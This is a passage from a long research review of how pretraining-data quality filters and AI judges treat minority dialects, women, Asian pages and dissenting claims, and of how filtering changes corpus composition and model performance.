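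To compare dialects more directly, Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on documents from RedPajama-v2. They selected equal numbers of documents that the detector labeled, with at least 80% confidence, as AAL or as White Mainstream English (WME), their term for the variety associated with white Americans and common on Wikipedia. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAL documents lower average scores than the WME documents.

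The main problem with this result is the detector. Three native AAL speakers, all with some background in linguistics, checked a sample of the C4 documents it had labelled as AAL. Fewer than half contained any AAL features, and the share fell as the detector became more confident:

| Detector's confidence that a document is AAL | Share with AAL features, according to annotators |
|---|---|
| 50–60% | 44.7% |
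| 60–70% | 36.3% |
| 70–80% | 36.7% |
| 80–90% | 30.9% |
| 90% or more | 23.0% |

Many of the documents wrongly labelled as AAL were lists of search terms and musicians' names. Only about 30% of the C4 documents labelled AAL with at least 80% confidence, the threshold used to test the filters, would actually be AAL. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAL" documents in that test weren't in AAL. Some of the apparent penalty for dialect may therefore come from filters correctly rejecting spam. The labelling errors could also hide a larger penalty for real AAL, and the average scores don't show which effect is present.

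Length is another problem. The researchers matched the two groups where they could, but the WME documents still averaged 785 words against 510 for the AAL documents. Lucy and colleagues found that longer pages scored higher under every scoring filter they tested except the perplexity filter. Deas and colleagues also compared average scores rather than the share of documents above a cut-off, so their results don't give a retention ratio. With hundreds of thousands of documents, even a trivial difference in averages can be statistically significant.

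Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that used Wikipedia as their reference corpus, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains little AAL. These classifiers may have favoured AAL documents for their topic rather than their dialect. Lucy and colleagues found that a classifier trained on Wikipedia favoured pages about music, and many of the documents that the AAL detector picks out mention musicians.

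In a second experiment, Deas and colleagues collected AAL from known sources: transcripts of conversations, hip-hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. Filters therefore treat different kinds of AAL quite differently, but the experiment can't measure a dialect penalty because it had no matching texts in WME. Transcripts of everyday speech are also rare online, so their higher scores do little to keep AAL in a web corpus.

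Keeping more of the labelled documents wouldn't necessarily give a model a fair picture of AAL either. Among the C4 texts that contained AAL features, the annotators thought 51% probably weren't written by a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to be written by a person, and others came from companies imitating AAL in advertisements. About 12% of the documents that the detector labelled as AAL in C4 shared long phrases with hip-hop lyrics.

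### The same content in two dialects

In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-4, with matched pairs of tweets, one in African American Language (AAL) and one in standard American English. They asked the models to describe the person who wrote each tweet. The models associated the AAL writers with more negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and more criminality.

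In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) found a flaw in these pairs. Crowdworkers had written the standard versions by "translating" AAL tweets, and were told to correct the punctuation, spell out acronyms and remove emoticons. They often removed swear words too, although they were told to keep most of them. Among the pairs that Harvey and colleagues found by searching for common swear words, more than 10% had more swearing in the AAL version than in the translation. A model might therefore have reacted to informality or swearing rather than to AAL.

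Harvey and colleagues instead generated equivalent requests in several dialects by applying grammatical patterns that linguists have documented. Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, gave worse answers to the requests in minority dialects, and typing errors widened the gap. The objection about formality and swearing applies less to this result.

Hofmann's experiment measured what models infer about an author, and the Rufus audit measured how well a chatbot answers. Neither study tested a model rating documents for a training corpus. The results make a dialect penalty in filtering more plausible, especially when a large language model does the rating, but they don't show how large it would be.

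### The people a text is about

Filters can also affect how often a corpus mentions people from different groups, regardless of who wrote the text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, studied this effect in filters meant to remove harmful text. They first reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and training corpora, and sorted the filtering methods into eight types, including word lists, toxicity classifiers and blocked websites. They found that developers had become less likely to disclose their methods. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, among others, didn't mention how the developers filtered harmful text.

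The researchers then tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents. They used software to find people's names in the text and look up each person's gender and origin in a database built from Wikidata, a public collection of facts linked to Wikipedia. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that four of the filters removed.

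| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier based on Reddit links | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically make women less visible. The effect is fairly consistent in direction but small. Women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. Based on the figures in their table, C4's word list would reduce that to about 21.2%, while the quality classifier based on Reddit links would raise it to about 24.7%. A developer who used both would probably end up with a larger share of mentions of women than in the original crawl.

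The larger losses under the word list partly reflect the list's purpose. Among the Western women in sentences that the harm filters flagged, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the most common occupations before filtering. The men's occupations hardly changed. The harm filters also worked on single sentences, whereas C4's developers deleted whole pages, so the real losses could be larger. The quality classifiers, with only 1,000 word features, were much cruder than those developers use.

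Famous people make up most of this sample because the software counted only names with a Wikidata entry. The results therefore provide little evidence about ordinary people, and none about whether filters remove women's own writing more or less often than men's.

### Countries and languages

Several of the filters in *AboutMe* removed English-language pages from Asia at relatively high rates. The widest gap that Lucy and colleagues highlight came from CLD2, a language-identification program, which removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. The effect on the corpus is much smaller than 2.4-fold, because CLD2 removed only about 5% of all pages. If it removed, say, 4% of Northern European pages and 9.6% of East Asian ones, it would keep 96% and 90.4%, and the number of East Asian pages relative to Northern European ones would fall by about 6%.

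The real losses could be larger, because the study included only pages that another language identifier had already rated as at least 50% likely to be English. That step would have excluded some English pages that mix in other languages or use unfamiliar names.

The researchers found no general tendency for the filters to favour rich countries. National GDP correlated weakly with the scores from three filters, but the correlation disappeared when they left out China, which has a very large economy and often had the lowest scores.

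Filters can also apply preferences learned from English text to other languages. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) extended the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers to more than 100 languages. They translated about five million non-English pages into English, scored the translations with the English classifiers, and trained a small model to predict those scores from the original text, so a Japanese page scores well if the model predicts that an English classifier would rate its translation highly.

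The researchers report that this introduced no English-centric bias, based on how models trained on the selected text performed. Small models trained in Chinese, Japanese, French and Portuguese averaged 36.0% on questions about regional knowledge, compared with 35.3% for models trained on text selected by a classifier built with examples in each language. A larger multilingual model scored 61.6% on a test of cultural knowledge, compared with 61.4% for its counterpart. When the researchers trained the small scoring model on English pages alone, the score on the cultural test fell to 59.3%.

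These results are reassuring about the method, but they are weaker evidence on whether it removes some groups' writing more than others'. Both sides of the main comparison used filtered text, so a loss common to both filters wouldn't show up. Multiple-choice benchmarks also cover only a small part of what a region's web pages contain. Sabolčec and colleagues state that their conclusion assumes the English classifier and the underlying language model are unbiased, which is the point in dispute.

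Their design also protected smaller languages by keeping the top 10% of pages within each language, so no language could lose its share to another. The classifier gave lower scores to text in languages missing from its training data, even when it could still tell good pages from bad. Other developers might use a single cut-off for all languages, which would remove more pages in the languages the classifier scored lower.

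### Adjusting for topic and length

Of these disparities, only the one affecting Asian pages has clearly survived an adjustment for both topic and length.

| Lower-scoring or more often removed | Adjusted for topic? | Adjusted for length? | Does the gap remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages from Asia, under language filters (Lucy and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for all four filters |
| Organisations' pages (Lucy and colleagues) | Yes | Not in the comparison within topics | Yes, for eight of nine filters |
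| Pages from less prestigious occupations (Lucy and colleagues) | No | No | Unknown |
| Articles from rural or less educated areas (Gururangan and colleagues) | No, but all are from school newspapers | No | Unknown |
| AAL documents (Deas and colleagues) | No | Only in part | Unknown |
| Mentions of women, under harm filters (Stranisci and Hardmeier) | No | No | Unknown |

Lucy and colleagues' adjustment was important because Asian websites differ from others in topic. About 29% of the East Asian sites were about manufacturing and equipment, which most of the filters score poorly. The researchers estimated the effects of topic, length, continent, type of owner and English-speaking status together. Topic usually affected the quality classifiers' scores more than geography did, but Asia still had the lowest language-filter scores of any continent after the adjustment. The adjustment used 50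 broad topics, so differences within a topic could still account for part of the gap.

Lucy and colleagues looked at the paragraphs that had lowered the pages' scores and found two causes. Some pages contained other languages, such as a Chinese translation beside the English text. A developer building an English corpus has some reason to remove these pages, although this also discards their English text. In other cases, the language filters mistook English for another language because the text contained unfamiliar names of people, places or products.

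## Do AI judges mark down dissenting claims, including correct ones?

The audits of web filters described so far can't show whether a filter removes dissent, because they grouped documents by dialect, origin, topic or the people mentioned rather than by agreement with expert or majority opinion. Gururangan and colleagues came closest by comparing reliable and unreliable news outlets, which their copy of GPT-3's filter scored much alike, but an outlet can be unreliable without dissenting.

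The remaining evidence is indirect. Researchers have tested whether AI judges side with a majority when the instructions mention one, and whether judges agree with experts about which research is promising. Older judges often sided with the majority, and some cheaper models still do, but the newest large models mostly don't. None of these experiments used web documents, and they don't show how a judge treats a correct page when most other pages are wrong.

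### Telling the judge what most people prefer

The bandwagon effect is the tendency to favour whatever most people supposedly believe. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, tested for it as part of a set of tests called CoBBLEr. They had 16 language models answer 50 questions and then compare pairs of the answers. For the bandwagon test, they added an invented statistic to the instructions, such as a claim that 85% of people thought one of the two answers was better.

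The researchers calculated that a judge choosing at random would side with the invented majority 25% of the time. Ten of the 16 models did so more than 70% of the time, including ChatGPT at 86%. People given a similar task were also swayed, but less than most of the models, siding with the majority 47% of the time. GPT-4 did so 0% of the time. A judge that ignored the statistic should still have agreed with it sometimes, so GPT-4 may have been reacting against it. Some other low scores mean little because those models often failed to give a usable verdict.

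A judge may also change its verdict when it sees the same question twice. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore compared the effect of adding a cue with that of simply repeating the question. They tested six judges on pairs of answers, 150 for the claimed majority and 150 for a fake citation attached to one answer. The table gives the share of verdicts that stayed the same.

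| Judge | Plain repetition | Claimed majority | Fake citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 68.8% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 63.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 79.1% | 78.7% |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 69.0% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 61.0% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 71.0% | 77.9% |

The claimed majority changed more verdicts than repetition did for every judge. The difference was largest for Claude 3.5, at about 30 verdicts in 100, yet it was among the models least affected by fake citations. GPT-4-Turbo changed about 22 more verdicts in 100 under a claimed majority, although GPT-4 had never followed one in CoBBLEr. The two experiments used different versions of the model and different measures, so neither gives a fixed measure of how readily a model follows a majority.

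In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff repeated most of these tests on newer judges in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. They called an effect a bias only if the judge's rate of wrong reactions was clearly above 5 prompts in 100 beyond chance. None of the five large language models from 2026, which included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed a bias by this standard when given a claimed majority opinion. Qwen3.8-27B, also one of the five, changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, which was too close to the threshold to count.

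The same experiment covered eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Five showed a bandwagon bias. Perplexity Decider and Clef, both adapted from Qwen3.8-27B, changed 26 and 27 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, more than four times as many as Qwen itself. Lukassen and colleagues can't say which part of the adaptation or of their querying method caused the increase.

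The result for typed models may be more relevant to filtering than the reassuring result for large models. A developer has to score billions of pages, and the typical large model in this experiment cost 37 times as much per judgment as the typical typed model. That difference gives developers a reason to filter with typed models, though the experiment doesn't show that any of them do.

Cues mostly changed verdicts that were close calls. In all but two of the tests, the typed models reversed 30% of the verdicts to which they had given a probability below 0.6, and 3% of those above 0.9. A page about a question with mixed evidence is probably a close call for most judges, so majority opinion may sway them most on the questions where dissent is most reasonable.

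### Citations and tone

Authority bias is the tendency to credit a claim more because an authority appears to support it. Ye and colleagues found that some AI judges openly preferred answers with citations, even though the citations were fake. Fake web addresses influenced the judges less than fake books or quotations.

By 2026 the reaction had reversed, at least for invented sources. When Lukassen and colleagues attached a fake citation to the worse of two answers, the median typed model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%, but it fell to 41% when they attached the citation to the better answer. The 2026 large models also showed a bias when the citation was on the better answer. Some of the citations were implausible, so the models may have been right to distrust them. But a judge that can't tell an obscure source from an invented one could also mark down a patients' group for citing an obscure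 report. Testing that would require real citations.

Tone had the largest effect on the typed models. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered a typical typed model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and the 2026 large models showed the same bias. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, which would justify part of the drop. If people who contradict a consensus tend to write angrily, a judge could remove many of their pages for tone without reacting to their claims.

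Like the earlier experiments on AI judges, these used pairs of answers, not single web pages. The instructions also stated the majority's opinion, which a filter's instructions normally don't do. A large model has presumably learned from its training text what most people say about a topic, but the experiments don't test whether it uses that knowledge to mark down pages that disagree. Some dissenting pages mention the majority's opinion, with phrases like "most doctors will tell you otherwise", so the bandwagon results may apply more directly to them.

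### Judging which research is promising

Research proposals are closer to dissenting claims, since a good one may depart from what its field expects. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the AI safety proposal that experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals whose ratings differed by at least two points and for which the researchers reported strong confidence.

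Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Guessing on 92 pairs would give 50% on average, with a standard error of about 5 points, so Fable 5 scored only about two standard errors above chance. It did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, there was some evidence that models put too much weight on how well each one answered it. A judge that does this might undervalue a proposal that argues the question is the wrong one.

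Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance on this benchmark. It has too few pairs to rank one model against another reliably. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion, in which case the benchmark measures first impressions.

TASTE shows that models are poor at predicting expert preferences in this field. It doesn't show that they prefer conventional proposals, and its design would hide some of the relevant cases. The correct answer is whatever the experts chose, so a model that favored a proposal the experts wrongly dismissed would be marked wrong. Filtering for confident ratings and large gaps also removes many of the proposals experts are unsure about, which may often include unorthodox work.

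*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also relies on human opinion. It contains 1,099 proposals reconstructed from submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and labelled with the reviewers' soundness scores. These scores are probably a fairer standard for unorthodox work than overall preference, because a reviewer can consider a method sound without liking the idea behind it.

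*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) gives clearer evidence of the direction of models' preferences. Trehan and Chopra gave models 80 choices between possible next steps, taken from 19 machine-learning papers, and compared the models' choices with those of the papers' authors. Several models shared some preferences that the authors didn't hold, including a recurring one for scaling up or generalising the existing result. That looks like a preference for safe, familiar research, although the authors' choices weren't necessarily bolder. If AI judges share these preferences, a second judge from another developer may reject the same claims as the first.

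One result supports a presumption against unusual ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals, which AI agents wrote from the literature up to the end of 2025, with papers published in the same fields in 2026. Experts who didn't know the ideas' sources gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals that matched no human paper, which suggests that most of these proposals were weak rather than overlooked opportunities. But the study tested models as authors, and their unusual ideas may be worse than a human dissenter's. The experts may also share their field's blind spots, and a year of papers can't include an idea that the field adopts a decade later.

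AI judges could also disadvantage dissenters by favouring high-status authors. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, a draft project page, describes another study in which AI reviewers favoured authors from elite institutions. The page marks these details as unverified, so they are weak evidence.

### Most dissent is wrong

Suppose that 1,000 documents contradict the consensus and 20 of them are right. If an AI judge removes 90% of the documents regardless of merit, it discards 882 wrong ones and 18 right ones, leaving 98 wrong and 2 right.

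A developer could defend this filter because 98% of the documents it removed were wrong, and a model that learns by predicting text can learn false claims as readily as true ones. It is also reasonable for a judge to rate a dissenting claim as probably wrong when it can't check the claim, since the odds against it are 49 to 1. Even so, the judge has a conventionality bias as defined earlier, because it favors conventional documents over the 18 correct dissenting ones even when the conventional documents are no more accurate.

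Whether the removal is worthwhile depends on what the documents are worth. If a right document adds value *v* and a wrong one does harm *c*, removing them helps when 882*c* is greater than 18*v*, which means when *v* is less than 49*c*. More generally, if a share *b* of dissenting documents is right and the judge removes right and wrong ones at the same rate, the break-even point is

*v* / *c* = (1 − *b*) / *b*.

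| Share of dissenting documents that are right | How many times the harm of a wrong document a right one must be worth |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 |
| 2% | 49 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 30% | 2.3 |

The share of dissenting claims that are correct surely varies by field. Almost nobody who disputes basic arithmetic is right, while people who dispute dietary advice or early news reports may be right fairly often. Removing dissent at the same rate in every field would therefore suit some subjects and do damage in others.

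A right document could also do more than 49 times as much good as a wrong one does harm. The first accurate report of a drug's side effect may be the only page from which a model could learn about it, whereas one more page repeating a familiar falsehood probably does little extra harm. But training on all 1,000 documents also exposes the model to the 980 wrong ones, so keeping the right ones helps only if the model, or someone who questions it, can tell which they are.

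A judge that was better at telling right documents from wrong ones would ease the conflict. If it still removed 90% of the wrong documents but only half of the right ones, 98 wrong and 10 right would remain, and the right share would rise from 2% to about 9%. The results on TASTE suggest that judges may not be able to do this when claims are hard to verify, although claims on web pages are often easier to check than the promise of a research proposal.

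Totals across many subjects can also hide what happens to a single question. Suppose all 20 right documents concern the same question, and another 5,000 documents repeat the mistaken consensus about it. Before filtering, one document in 251 is right. If the filter keeps all the conventional documents and only two of the right ones, the share falls to one in 2,501. A model trained on the result may learn almost nothing about the disagreement. Losing wrong dissent also does harm, because a model needs examples of a mistaken argument to describe the dispute or explain why the argument fails.

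### A test with matched documents

Researchers could measure the effect of dissent directly by writing pairs of documents that match in style, tone, sourcing and length but take opposite positions on, for example, whether a drug causes a certain side effect. The judge would score each document separately, using a real filter's prompt and cut-off.

Truth complicates the comparison. Where the consensus is right, the dissenting document is wrong, so a lower score might reflect accuracy. The test therefore also needs questions on which the consensus is wrong. Let *C* be the extra credit a judge gives for agreeing with the consensus and *T* the extra credit it gives for being correct. The conventional document's score minus the dissenting document's score is then

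- *C* + *T* where the consensus is right
- *C* − *T* where the consensus is wrong.

*C* is the average of the two gaps, and *T* is half their difference. On a scale from 0 to 5, gaps of 1.4 and 0.6 would mean that the judge gives 1.0 point for agreeing with the consensus and 0.4 for being correct. A judge that scored claims only on correctness would have gaps of equal size and opposite sign.

The calculation assumes that the judge identifies true claims equally well in both sets of questions. It may do worse where most of its training text is mistaken, and *C* would then reflect gaps in the judge's knowledge as well as a preference for popular claims. The difference matters for fixing the judge, but the filter would remove the same pages in either case.

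An experiment with about 200 pairs, split evenly between the two sets of questions, would have an 80% chance of detecting a *C* of 0.2 if the gaps have a standard deviation of 1 point across pairs. A word-count classifier would be a useful control for a large language model because it should barely react to such pairs.

Matched pairs can't show how much real dissent a filter removes, because real dissenters may write differently and cite different sources. To measure that, researchers would have to label a sample of web pages by stance and compare the share of dissenting and conventional pages that the filter keeps. If the filter removed real dissent heavily but treated the matched pairs alike, the cause would be something that accompanies dissent, such as tone or sourcing.

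The hardest part of testing this is finding questions on which the expert consensus is wrong. Popular misconceptions are easy to collect, but experts usually give the unpopular answer in those cases, so a judge that always follows experts would look open to dissent.

### Vindicated dissents and hindsight

Past disputes in which the experts were wrong are a poor test of how a current AI judge treats correct dissent, because the judge has learned from text written after those disputes ended. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until evidence from the sea floor persuaded them in the 1960s. A page defending continental drift now states the conventional view, so a judge could give it a high score and still mark down dissent. Disguising the page as an article from the 1920s wouldn't help, because the judge could still recognise the theory.

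A model trained only on text from before the vindication doesn't have this problem. If a judge's training text ended in 1930, for example, it would include the case for continental drift and the objections to it, but not the outcome. Researchers could give the judge matched documents for and against the theory and see whether it marked down the side that later won.

The test would also need dissents that failed, such as the rival theory that the continents had separated because the Earth was expanding. If it included only successful dissents, a judge that favoured every unpopular theory would get a perfect score.

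A commenter on the LessWrong post *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* proposes a more recent version of the idea for testing a model's research ideas. A model whose training ended just after the release of DiffPure, a defence against attacks on AI systems, would be asked for the best way to defeat DiffPure. An evaluator would then compare its suggestion with DiffAttack, a method that later worked. The same training cut-off would also work for testing a judge that scores documents.

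A model trained on text from before 1930 would be weaker than a current judge, because much less text survives from that period than exists on the web. It could also learn how the disputes ended from wrongly dated pages, modern introductions to old books, or recent examples used to teach it to follow a scoring prompt. Finding a bias in this model would show that training on a period's text can produce one, but not how large the bias is in the judges that developers use now. To measure those judges without hindsight, researchers could record their scores for currently disputed claims and wait for the disputes to end. The dispute over continental drift took about 50 years to end.

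## What does filtering change in the corpus and in the model trained on it?

Quality filters change the mix of subjects and genres that a model learns from. They usually raise its scores on exam-style tests and make it worse at predicting ordinary web text. This tradeoff is often worthwhile when computing power is scarce, but recent experiments suggest that a large enough model with enough training does better when trained on unfiltered text. Few studies have tested how filtering affects a model's ability to handle minority dialects or cultures, and there is even less evidence about minority views.

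### Subjects and genres

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats. They used large language models to label a sample of pages, then trained small classifiers to reproduce the labels. They had already removed much of the garbage from the corpus through rule-based cleaning and deduplication. They then scored the pages with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters and kept the top 15% of the text for each filter.

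Each value in the table is a category's share of the filtered text divided by its share before filtering. A value of 1 means no change. The first seven rows are topics and the rest are formats.

| Category | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|
| History | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Science and technology | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Health | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Social life | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Entertainment | 0.2 | 1.1 |
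| Games | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Fashion and beauty | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Knowledge articles | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Academic writing | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Creative writing | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Personal blogs | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| News articles | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Comment sections | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| User reviews | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Each filter kept 15% of the text overall, so a value of 4.0 means the FineWeb-Edu filter kept about 60% of the history text. It kept about 3% of the entertainment text. The DCLM filter changed the mix of topics less and favoured conversational formats, as expected of a filter trained on Reddit posts and chatbot answers.

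News articles fell from 9.0% of the text to 3.9%. This supports an earlier suggestion, based on a handful of cases, that the DCLM filter treats news as low quality.

If dissenters tend to write on blogs and forums, filters that remove those formats could remove dissent as a side effect. Of two widely used filters, FineWeb-Edu's cut personal blogs from 22.9% to 16.2% of the text and comment sections from 8.3% to 4.4%, while DCLM's increased both shares. The FineWeb-Edu filter could therefore plausibly reduce the share of dissent in this way, and the DCLM filter may increase it, although either could still reject the dissenting posts within a format it favours.

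For *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an English corpus of two trillion tokens and recorded what each filtering stage removed. A small model that imitates GPT-4o's ratings scored pages for writing, coherence, completeness and safety. Removing every page that fell short on any of the four reduced the corpus from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. Adult pages, online communities, games and reference pages lost the most, while religion and clothing lost very little.

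Most rejected pages failed on format because they had garbled text, broken sentences or too much clutter. Li and colleagues contrast this with rejection for factual errors or poor opinions, but none of the four scores was designed to measure accuracy or opinion. If members of an online community write in fragments, the filter will remove what they know along with their style.

Li and colleagues also used entropy to compare how evenly several corpora cover 26 broad subjects. Entropy is highest when every subject has an equal share, and raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an equivalent number of equally common subjects. That number is about 21.7 for Common Crawl, 19.8 for DCLM and 13.3 for FineWeb-Edu. FineWeb-Edu's three largest subjects make up 48.2% of its documents.

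Filtering does not always narrow the range, though. When Li and colleagues used 105 finer categories, DCLM was more evenly spread than Common Crawl, with a balance equivalent to about 70 equally sized categories against 60. FineWeb-Edu had about 45. These counts measure only the balance between subjects. Li and colleagues' own judge removed a third of the documents but left the entropy almost unchanged.

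Cleaning rules may discard more than the judge does. The usual rules would have left Li and colleagues, who developed CuraWeb, with 12.7 billion of 39.1 billion documents. They dropped five rules, loosened three and exempted pages about mathematics, science and code, and kept 34.2 billion. Models with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) averaged 48.1% on ten tests when trained on CuraWeb, compared with 46.3% for DCLM and 44.3% for FineWeb-Edu. Li and colleagues also changed how they removed duplicates and sampled pages, so the higher average can't be attributed to the looser rules alone.

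### How much of the benefit comes from the mix

A filter may help because it picks better pages, or because it picks more pages on subjects that appear in tests. Wettig and colleagues separated these effects by selecting random pages to match each filter's mix of topics and formats. They trained models with about a billion parameters on each version, gave them nine tests, and measured their perplexity on text held out from the corpus before quality filtering.

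| Training text | Average test score | Perplexity on held-out web text |
|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 51.6 | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 54.2 | 14.7 |
| Random pages in FineWeb-Edu's mix | 53.8 | 12.9 |
| DCLM filter | 55.1 | 14.0 |
| Random pages in DCLM's mix | 52.8 | 12.5 |

The mix of subjects and genres alone recovers 84% of the FineWeb-Edu filter's gain, but only 35% of the DCLM filter's. In this experiment, the FineWeb-Edu filter therefore worked mainly by changing that mix. Judged by these tests, a history page it rejected was not much worse as training data than one it kept.

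The FineWeb-Edu filter raised perplexity from 12.1 to 14.7, while its mix of topics and formats alone raised it to 12.9. Perplexity multiplies across words, so the fair comparison uses logarithms, which gives increases of ln(14.7/12.1) = 0.195 and ln(12.9/12.1) = 0.064. Choosing particular pages within each topic and format therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the damage to prediction, but only about a sixth of the gain on tests.

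Some of that damage doesn't matter, since few people need a model that predicts product listings well. The perplexity figure averages over the whole web corpus, so it doesn't show which pages became harder to predict.

Page-by-page selection was more useful when the mix was already good. Wettig and colleagues designed a mix of topics and formats to suit two of the tests, MMLU and HellaSwag (a test of everyday reasoning). Training on random pages from that mix gave a score of 54.6, and training on pages chosen from it by the FineWeb-Edu filter gave 56.2. The best mixes for the two tests were also very different. The one for MMLU had 6.4 times the usual share of science and technology, while the one for HellaSwag had half the usual share of science and technology and nearly three times the usual share of text about homes and hobbies.

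### What the quality score measures

Average test scores can hide losses of this kind. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The DCLM filter raised the MMLU score from 54.6 to 63.1. On two tests of miscellaneous facts, scores fell slightly, from 43.8 to 43.4 on TriviaQA and from 25.6 to 24.4 on WebQuestions. These declines may be noise, but a filter that improved knowledge in general should have raised both scores.

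The same paper compared the DCLM filter with one that selects pages resembling the questions in 39 benchmarks. The pages the two filters ranked in the top 10% overlapped by only 32%, yet the models trained on their selections performed almost equally well. If a good filter rejects a page, that is therefore weak evidence that the page is useless, because another good filter may well have kept it.

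Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, tested whether filtering makes a model better at predicting the reference set of good examples used to build the filter, as it should if the filter finds similar text. They built filters from several reference sets, kept different shares of a web corpus and trained models with 350 million parameters. With most reference sets, stricter filtering raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But prediction of the reference set improved only up to a point and then got worse. With two of the sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

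This happens because these classifiers score a page by how much more probable it is in the reference set than on the web. Suppose a reference set is half textbook prose and half chatty explanation, while 10% of web pages are textbook prose, 30% are chatty explanation and the rest are neither. Textbook prose is then 5 times as common in the reference set as on the web, and chatty explanation only 1.7 times. A filter that keeps the highest-scoring 40% of web pages keeps both kinds, but one that keeps only 10% keeps just the textbook prose. The model is then trained on no chatty explanation, even though it makes up half of the text its developers chose as good.

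In effect, the classifier filters its own reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by dividing one reference set into ten groups by score. As the filter became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top group and much worse at the bottom one. Adding informal or dialect text to a reference set may therefore do little to protect such text if similar pages are already common on the web and the cut-off is strict.

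In another experiment, the researchers made a reference set large enough to train on. A model trained directly on this set reached 50.1% accuracy. When they instead used the set to filter the web and trained a model on the top 1% of pages, it reached 53.8%. They conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text, not by finding a small subset of excellent text.

The conclusion that filtering helps by removing garbage fits only part of the evidence. If that were the only cause, the gains should have levelled off once the garbage was gone, but accuracy on ARC-Easy generally kept rising as the filter became stricter. The researchers also found that the filter selected for text that resembles the test, which must account for some of the benefit.

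*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* tests whether classifier scores behave like a scale of quality. In a control experiment, the researchers made bad text by shuffling the words of some documents. Training on cleaner text mostly helped the model predict the worse text too, as it should if the ranking reflects quality. The classifier's scores did not show this pattern, and on several measures pages with middling scores were better training material than those with the highest or lowest scores. One classifier had also learned to prefer short documents because its reference set happened to contain them. In a plain-language summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, the researchers write that current filters "may not measure data quality as directly as commonly assumed".

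### Training without a filter

Most comparisons of filters fix the amount of training, so any text used in training displaces other text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) removed that limit in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They made five filtered versions of a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl.

| Filter | Share of the text left |
|---|---|
| Stop words (requires at least two very common English words) | 50.4% |
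| Repetition | 45.3% |
| English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these three filters and other rules) | 13% |
| DCLM (RefinedWeb, then deduplication and the quality classifier) | 2.1% |

They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, repeating the text as many times as was useful, and compared the best result from each version regardless of how much compute it took. Their main measure was loss, the logarithm of perplexity, averaged over C4, FineWeb-Edu, and the synthetic texts in Cosmopedia. All three are conventional, and C4 and FineWeb-Edu are themselves filtered, so the comparison should have favoured filtering.

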